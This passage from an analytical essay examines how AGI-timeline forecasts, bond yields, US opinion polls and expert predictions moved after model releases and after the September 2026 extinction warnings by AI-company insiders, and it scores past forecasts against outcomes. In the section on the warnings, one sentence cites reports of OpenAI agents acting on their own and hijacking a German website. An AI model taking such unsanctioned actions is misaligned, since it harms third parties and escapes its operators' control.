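1. **Choose the events before looking at the forecasts.** Andrews and Farboodi took major updates to the flagship models of four leading labs. Their rule keeps out releases chosen because the forecasts moved, but their list lacks Claude Opus 4.5 and the papers of April 2022. A study of forecasters should probably include important papers too.
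2. **Measure the probability of AGI by a fixed year.** This avoids the problems with median dates.
3. **Compare the releases with ordinary dates.** As with the bond yields, the researcher would measure the same change around thousands of randomly chosen dates in the same year.
4. **Hold the forecasters fixed.** The main comparison should use people who had forecast before the release, with equal weights, and the study should report newcomers separately. People who return to revise are probably the ones most impressed by the news, so it should also count those who left their forecasts unchanged.
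5. **Check again after 30 and 90 days.** A revision based on mood should have faded by then.

Checking for a reversal after 90 days can miss one that comes later. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI was still 2032 about three months after its low in August 2020, but it was 2047 by October 2021. A longer wait would include more releases, since Andrews and Farboodi list 16 release dates in 2025, an average of one every 23 days. They handle overlapping windows with a regression that lets several releases affect the same day, but it works best if every release has a similar effect, which seems unlikely here.

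A study could also track the same people's forecasts on unrelated dangers. If users who moved their AGI dates earlier after a release also gave higher chances of an epidemic that week, mood would be a more likely explanation.

### Do the related questions agree?

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence. A superintelligent system should meet every requirement of the stricter AGI question, so it shouldn't arrive before that question resolves. A reader of Leong's 2023 post noticed that the forecasts seemed inconsistent, because the two AGI dates were nearly eight years apart but the median wait for superintelligence was only three and a half years.

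| When | Time between the two AGI dates | Median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nearly 8 years | 42.6 months |
| Late October 2025 | About 68 months | 32.8 months |
| After mid-May 2026 | About 38 months | 28.1 months |

The mismatch has shrunk, and it may never have been a contradiction, because medians don't add up the way averages do. Suppose the wait for weak AGI has a 60% chance of being one year and a 40% chance of being ten years, and the further wait for superintelligence independently has the same chances. Each median is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both waits are short, so the median total wait is 11 years. Forecasts of superintelligence have this kind of long tail. In October 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from about 9 months to more than 11 years. Different people also answer the two kinds of question,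 and only 332 were forecasting superintelligence at that time.

The forecast for human-level intelligence before 2040 is harder to reconcile with the stricter AGI question. Its probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023, yet in October 2025 forecasters on the stricter question still gave a 25% chance of a date after June 2045. The robotics requirement could explain some of the gap, as could differences in who answers each question.

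Metaculus is much less informative about catastrophe. Its 1% figure for human extinction within five years of AGI has little room to fall and comes from only 168 people. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, so a user who cares only about points has no reason to give a high number.

Two other questions cover parts of the risk. In a copy from about spring 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. If a global catastrophe were certain, these figures would imply a 7.5% chance of AI killing that many. They are compatible with a 1% risk if the chance of a global catastrophe is about 13%, but the questions cover different periods and outcomes. Without a dated history of these forecasts, we can't tell whether they moved when the AGI dates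 did.

### What bond investors did

Bond traders lose money if they misjudge the future, so their reactions are a useful comparison with those of unpaid forecasters. In theory, expectations of advanced AI should raise long-term bond yields. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so lenders would want a higher return. Halperin, who had asked about the newcomers in April 2022, was one of the economists who developed this argument.

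Andrews and Farboodi instead found that yields on US government bonds fell around the 30 releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the releases where the Metaculus date had moved earlier.

The table shows how often randomly chosen dates in the same year would produce a change at least as large, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

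| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| The 17 where the Metaculus date moved earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| The 13 where it moved later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

A second test keeps the actual spacing of the releases and shifts the bond data relative to them, so it does not require the releases to have come at random times. The results are similar but weaker, at 3% for the 17 releases in the shorter window and 12% in the longer one. No single release accounts for the finding, but removing certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant.

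An earlier version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. The 2025 releases therefore provided a partial test on new data. The 2025 estimates are in the same direction but less precise.

In the shorter window, the 20-year yield tended to fall most when the Metaculus date moved earlier by the most, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two changes. This suggests that the Metaculus movements aren't just noise from whoever happened to visit the site, but it doesn't prove that they were justified, because investors and forecasters may have shared the same excitement. In the longer window the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

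It is much harder to say what investors had come to believe. In a simple model, the fall in yields would mean that the average release lowered expected yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have needed to give such outcomes a chance of at least 2.9% a year before ChatGPT, which is difficult to believe. Andrews and Farboodi themselves regard the model's assumptions as implausible, and they discuss several other explanations:

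- AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares. Those who rely on safe bonds would then expect to be poorer, even if the economy as a whole grew faster.
- Wealthy people save more of their income, so gains from AI that go mainly to them could increase the demand for safe bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Hanno Lustig makes this argument with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear change around the releases, which counts against it.

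None of these explains why yields didn't rise around the releases where the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news about AI. The probability of human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17 releases. Most of that increase came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was later too close to 100% to rise much.

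The type of model also seems to matter. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed. If investors cared only about how soon powerful AI would arrive, impressive open and closed models should have moved yields in the same direction. Investors may be reacting partly to who will profit from AI, which a forecast of the AGI date doesn't measure.

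## Public polls and forecasts around the extinction warnings of September 2026

Model releases mainly give forecasters evidence about how soon AGI might arrive. In September 2026, people who worked at AI companies made the risk of human extinction a national news story in the United States, but said little about what their models could do. The month is therefore a useful test of whether news changes estimates of AI risk as well as timelines.

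### What the warnings said

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. Chen (2026) reported in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* that Hubinger also said the company had "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

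Chen's headline wrongly attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon and changed the deadline from about 2036 to 2030. A 10% risk spread over four years is more than twice as high per year as the same risk spread over ten, so anyone who read only the headline saw a much more alarming estimate than Hubinger's.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) covered the story for Axios the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, and Welch (2026) reported agreement from current staff in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on US companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. A week after the resignation, NPR published *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, in which Brumfiel (2026) wrote that fears of AI wiping out humanity were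 surging. On 28 September, Shammas (2026) described frightened parents for CNN in *Parents confront a new fear*.

As reported, the warnings conveyed what insiders believed and did not rest on a new experiment or measurement. Hubinger's figure was also in line with earlier estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome and a 10–20% estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in August. Hinton added that anyone giving such a number was "really just making a wild guess". A forecaster who already knew those figures learned little from another estimate above 10%.

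Two statements were more informative. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan, if accurate, is a fact about a leading company. The safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The word "now" suggests his estimate had risen. Most of the public had never heard of p(doom), so learning that people inside the labs feared extinction was a sensible reason for them to worry more. They had less reason to count each Anthropic employee who agreed as separate evidence, because colleagues see the same internal results.

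Other AI news makes the effect of the warnings hard to isolate. Days earlier, Altman had told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Scribner also pointed to recent reports of AI agents acting on their own, including one about OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website. Unlike a resignation, such an incident is direct evidence about how well companies control their systems. Someone who became more worried in September may have been reacting to the incidents, the warnings or both.

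### The question YouGov keeps asking

The polling company YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question that November and again about five months before the warnings (YouGov, 2026). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a result from late 2024 for what appears to be the same question.

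| Survey dates | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | ±0.7 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | ±2.2 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | ±2.8 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | ±3.8 |

(Only the last margin is the pollster's own, and it allows for weighting. The others assume a simple random sample, so the real margins are somewhat wider.)

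Concern was almost the same in April 2026 as three years earlier, although AI had improved enormously in between. The first survey took place about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. By late 2024 concern had fallen ten points, possibly because an initial scare had faded. It then rose nine points by April 2026, without any warnings like those of September. Since concern can change that much in less than a year and a half, a similar rise in the autumn of 2026 wouldn't be clear evidence that the warnings caused it.

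YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives had this concern. If liberals, moderates and conservatives were equally numerous, and moderates were halfway between the other two groups, about 52% of the public would have been concerned, seven points more than in April. Two polls the size of April's could differ by about five points through chance alone, so the rise would probably be real but modest.

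In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as a response to that week's warnings. But "increasingly" describes a trend across surveys, which could have begun well before the warnings. The article was also about the impact of AI in general, which includes effects such as job losses as well as extinction.

US opinion of AI had been getting worse for some time before the warnings. YouGov reported in 2025 that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In August 2026, three weeks before Coxon resigned, the Pew Research Center published *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Anyone who measured the warnings' effect by comparing polls from 2025 and late September 2026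 would therefore include a change that was already under way.

One question, worded identically in March and September, came much closer to a before-and-after comparison for the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. It described this as little changed from Quinnipiac's 30 March poll. If the warnings had made people more fearful of AI in general, answers to this question should have become more negative too. The result suggests that any extra worry was mostly about extinction, as would be expected if people were responding to the content of the warnings. The test is not strict, however, because many people had already turned against AI by March, and someone can fear extinction in ten years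 while finding AI useful in the meantime.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "could"

Several pollsters asked about extinction only after the warnings, and their results look dramatic compared with older ones. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Before the warnings, in late May and early June, the magazine The Argument found that only about a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction.

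Differences in question wording can explain most or all of the apparent near-tripling in fear of extinction over the summer in those figures. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans how likely they thought extinction was, only 11 days after YouGov had asked how concerned people were about it.

| What people agreed with | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
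| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| AI is likely to cause extinction | The Argument, May–June 2026 | About 25% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | About 67% |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |

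The figures in the first three rows differ by a factor of five, though hardly anything about AI can have changed between the two surveys. Asking whether people are "concerned" gets high numbers because their answers depend on both how likely they think an outcome is and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could reasonably say they are very concerned. Asking whether something "could" happen also gets high numbers, because people need only think it possible, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction.

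Even polls that use the word "likely" get different results. In another survey, YouGov found that 44% of Americans considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, twice the share Rethink Priorities found for the next 50 years, and that 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Many of these people presumably meant that they could imagine it, and would not have given it a high probability.

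The public's stated views on policy also depend on the answers a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose stopping until companies' systems could be evaluated for safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

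### Why did liberals move and conservatives not?

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. A subgroup of about 300 people has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the drop among conservatives could easily be noise, but the rise among liberals almost certainly isn't. If both groups had heard the same news and reacted in the same way, concern should have risen in both.

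These figures are more than three years apart, so they don't show that liberals changed their minds in September. Overall, 45% of people were concerned in April 2026. If 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives had already been concerned then, only about 30% of moderates could have been, again assuming three groups of equal size. Moderates were probably not that much calmer than both other groups. So either liberals became a good deal more worried between April and September, or conservatives were less worried in April and then returned to their 2023 level. In the second case, both groups would have become more worried in 2026, but the comparison with 2023 would not show it.

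Democrats and Republicans had also begun to differ before the warnings. The table shows the gap between them on several questions. The Politico row compares people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump.

| Question | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Early 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
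| Expect AI to affect society negatively | March–April 2026 | 51% | 41% | 10 points |
| AI development is moving too fast | May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The first row comes from YouGov, the second from the April survey described above, and the third from a poll for The Economist (YouGov, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the last row, which comes from another Economist poll held from 18 to 21 September.

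The partisan gap in Politico's September poll was no larger than the gaps on other questions earlier in the year. The 24-point gap counts only people who gave the strongest answer, and Republicans may have been more likely to call the risks somewhat serious, so it may not reflect a sudden split. In Politico's poll, 17% of the public were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to say so. There is therefore good evidence of a partisan gap but only weak evidence that the warnings widened it.

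Deference to party politicians is one plausible cause of the gap. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people tend to adopt the opinions of their own party's politicians once an issue becomes polarised. Liberals and conservatives may also have read different coverage, or trusted AI researchers to different degrees. Polls that record only a person's politics and level of concern can't separate these explanations. General trust in AI among conservatives doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Gallup found that Republicans' trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

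Changes in who identifies as liberal could also have contributed. YouGov surveys different people each time, and some who called themselves moderate in 2023 may call themselves liberal now. But even if a quarter of liberals in 2026 were new to the label and all of them were concerned about extinction, while the rest were no more worried than liberals had been in 2023, the liberal figure would be about 57%. That would explain only part of the rise to 61%.

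### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

YouGov's series began after ChatGPT's release, so it can't be used to measure how the release affected opinion. Hatz and colleagues asked elected officials from American counties, towns and cities the same questions before and after the release, surveying 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

| Officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
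|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |

The 20-point rise in negative views is far larger than the roughly six points that chance could easily produce. Over roughly the same period, AI researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The questions are too different for a precise comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that ChatGPT drew people's attention to things specialists already knew. Across both waves combined, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and people who know little about a subject have more to learn from news about it.

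The partisan pattern was the opposite of the one in 2026. Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points and Democratic support by nine. Democrats started at 75%, so they had less room to move, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the odds of support (supporters divided by everyone else) nearly tripled among Republicans and rose by three-quarters among Democrats. Officials from the two parties also held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, and liberals and conservatives in the general public were about equally worried in 2023. So AI news doesn't inevitably push one side further than the other, and the later gap probably has more to do with politics after 2023 than with the technology.

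Hatz and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the changes, and they say they can't rule out other influences. The year between their surveys also brought GPT-4, image generators and much coverage of AI's dangers. Other events could have influenced the September polls too, though over a shorter period.

### Is there any sign of fading?

If mood caused a rise in concern, the rise should fade once the coverage dies down. Testing this requires at least three surveys with the same question, one before the warnings, one soon after and one some months later. Quinnipiac's two surveys can't test this, because the second came only three weeks after the resignation, when AI was still in the news. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) repeated a familiar question on 5 November, but that question covers AI's effects in general, including jobs and deepfakes,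 so it is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a good baseline for a future test. It asked a core set of AI questions of about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and of a similar number in June and July. Its online panel recruits members by random selection, whereas YouGov's members sign themselves up. Comparing the two waves would also show how much the answers drift without such warnings.

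A later survey would still be hard to interpret. If concern stayed high, that might be a lasting response to the warnings, but it could just as easily be a response to newer events, such as the evidence in November that AI was speeding up its own development. Concern can also fade while AI keeps improving, as it did in YouGov's polls, where it fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024. That decline took more than a year and a half, so a poll in December 2026 would probably be too early to show whether the warnings had a lasting effect.

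### Forecasters and markets in the same weeks

Experienced forecasters had less reason than the public to react, because they already knew what many insiders believed. The few dated forecasts from that period show no sudden change. The odds Kokotajlo gave for AI taking over AI research before 2029 were about the same at the end of September as in August, and his group made its large revision only after METR's report in November.

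Metaculus's date for the stricter AGI question was seven months earlier in the copy saved after 10 November than in the one saved after mid-May. Because about half a year had passed between them, the remaining wait was roughly a year shorter. If each forecast assumed the same chance of AGI in every future year, that yearly chance would have risen from about 15% to about 18%. This change combines the effects of a summer of new models, the September warnings and METR's report. The two copies can't show how much of it, if any, came in September, or whether the date jumped that month and then moved back.

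Forecasts of risk are even less help. Metaculus' extinction forecast comes without a dated history, and LEAP's experts gave their catastrophe probabilities in May and June, before the warnings. Even if LEAP asked them again, their answers might change only slightly. For example, an expert who gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and thinks warnings like these are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, should move to about 4%. An expert who already expected such warnings either way should move less.

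A comparison with another group of experts would not fill the gap because, as with differently worded polls, the surveys asked different questions. Scribner reports a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity. Both estimates predate the warnings. If the higher one had come out in October, it could easily have been mistaken for panic among experts.

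Prediction markets are no better for estimating extinction risk, since nobody would be left to collect on a winning bet. Contracts on AGI dates avoid this problem, but the warnings contained little information about dates, so a trader could have become much more afraid of AGI without changing when they expected it to arrive.

In theory, fear of extinction should also affect bond yields, but Andrews and Farboodi's study covers releases only through December 2025. Extending it to September 2026 would add only one cluster of warnings, and yields move for so many other reasons that only a very large reaction would stand out from ordinary trading.

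## Scoring the revisions against what happened

Researchers can see from polls and market prices that an estimate moved, but they need an outcome to judge whether it moved by the right amount. Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue resolve within a year or two, so many can already be scored. If excitement pushed forecasts too high after each impressive release, later results should have fallen short of them. If forecasters instead learned too slowly, results should have kept arriving sooner than expected, even after each revision.

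One unexpected speed-up in AI can make dozens of forecasts too low at once, so a run of surprises in one direction doesn't prove that forecasters were careless. The most useful comparisons are between forecasts of the same result made before and after a piece of news.

### The tournament that closed before ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, working in teams and writing out their reasons. The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts show how accurate opinion was before the large revisions that followed.

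AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. The table adds three benchmarks, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
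| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be, because better language models helped with all of them. But the forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both fields expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

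In Hadshar's summary of the team discussions, some forecasters thought the latest progress in AI was a reason to expect more soon, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. Recent progress was the better guide in this case, although the reply is sensible advice against hype.

Other checks on early forecasts gave mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with events up to ChatGPT, and concluded that the researchers got the overall pace "just right". Yet Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both can be true, because the 32 milestones included tasks such as folding laundry, which AI still couldn't do. Forecasters therefore had good reason to expect faster progress in language models after 2022, but these results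 can't show whether 13 years was the right amount to move the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about their forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
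| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
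| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on three measures and too high on two. These forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old figure for OpenAI. Many respondents also assumed too little growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the three companies' true total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

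OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which allows a rough test of whether people overreacted. The median FrontierMath forecast before the announcement was below 24%, so it was at least 16 points too low. Since the median of all the forecasts was 40%, the median after the announcement must have been at least 40%. The later forecasts were therefore closer to the outcome unless their median was above about 57%. Different kinds of people may have responded before and after the announcement, but on this question a large response to the news was probably correct.

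On SWE-bench Verified, the same announcement may have misled people. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7%, but the model had five attempts at each problem. The survey counted only first attempts, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* puts the best such score that December at 62%. Anyone who extrapolated from 71.7% started almost ten points too high, and the median forecast was seven points too high. This can't be the whole explanation, because some respondents started from 55%. If the news did push forecasts too far, misreading the score is at least as likely a cause as excitement.

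### Todd's scorecard

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Some of his examples come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast then that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38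 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Researchers made their forecast a year after the survey that brought the HLMI date forward by 13 years, so that shift hadn't made them too optimistic about mathematics. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

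Todd says his forecasts of AI progress were too slow because he made two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Accuracy should improve when someone revises because of evidence, although Todd judged the improvement himself.

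His examples are mostly about mathematics, coding and revenue, where AI did especially well. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies for the end of 2026 may be too high.

Company leaders' predictions do worse under stricter scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks "the loudest public predictions" and counts a late arrival as a miss, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts.

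### Forecasts of task length

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. A model passed three hours before the survey closed.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by December, up from the 1.5-hour record in April, implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would have reached 6.4 hours. Like Todd, the panelists seem to have given too little weight to the recent speed-up.

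Superforecasters didn't always expect slower AI progress than experts, however. On the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' forecast for the arrival of advanced AI had been 14 years later than the experts'. The questions and people differed, but superforecasters evidently have no fixed tendency to expect slower progress.

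In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, would rise from five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra then raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

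*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, task length would reach a little over 50 hours by the end of December at that pace. Cotra's January forecast was therefore too low, but her revised one may prove too high. The comparison is rough because METR has since added longer tasks to its tests.

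A related forecast was too slow by years. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task AI could do without writing out its reasoning, known as its no-CoT time horizon. Their median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

Time horizons are an imprecise and uneven measure of AI progress, though. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who is wrong by a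 factor of two may have misjudged AI progress by a lot or a little, depending on where the error falls on the scale.

### Did forecasters overreact to disappointing models in 2025?

In 2025, several well-known forecasters moved their AGI dates later, and that August the public saw GPT-5 as a flop. If disappointment led forecasters to set those dates too late, the next results should have been better than they expected.

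*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, a modest improvement on the previous best of 20. Another LessWrong user called this strong evidence against the fastest growth curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. That user was right, since the record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. But the record then doubled within three weeks, coming close to four hours only a few months later than the curve had projected.

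The next releases of 2025 gave little reason for pessimism about AI progress. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "an on-trend improvement" over GPT-5, with a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which is too wide for this result alone to show whether progress had slowed.

Forecasts from that summer were also less accurate than earlier ones. At the turn of the year, the AI Digest respondents correctly forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August, Todd forecast only 32% for a year after that, and most LEAP panelists gave even less. Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low. Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, which was above the average for each group on the panel, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Disappointment could explain why the summer forecasts were so low, but the LEAP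 panelists may also have expected slower progress from the start.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were significantly better than its author had expected. The author's expectations rose, and Opus 4.6 still beat them. As in the card experiments, people may have revised their estimates too little in response to strong evidence.

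Moving estimates later was still reasonable for anyone who had expected the pace of *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was slower than that, and Todd now puts it at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But Lifland and Kokotajlo's own revised dates seem to have been somewhat too late. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, and the AI Futures Project reported that by April he had changed this to four months. He did so partly because METR had improved its measurements, a reason unrelated to mood.

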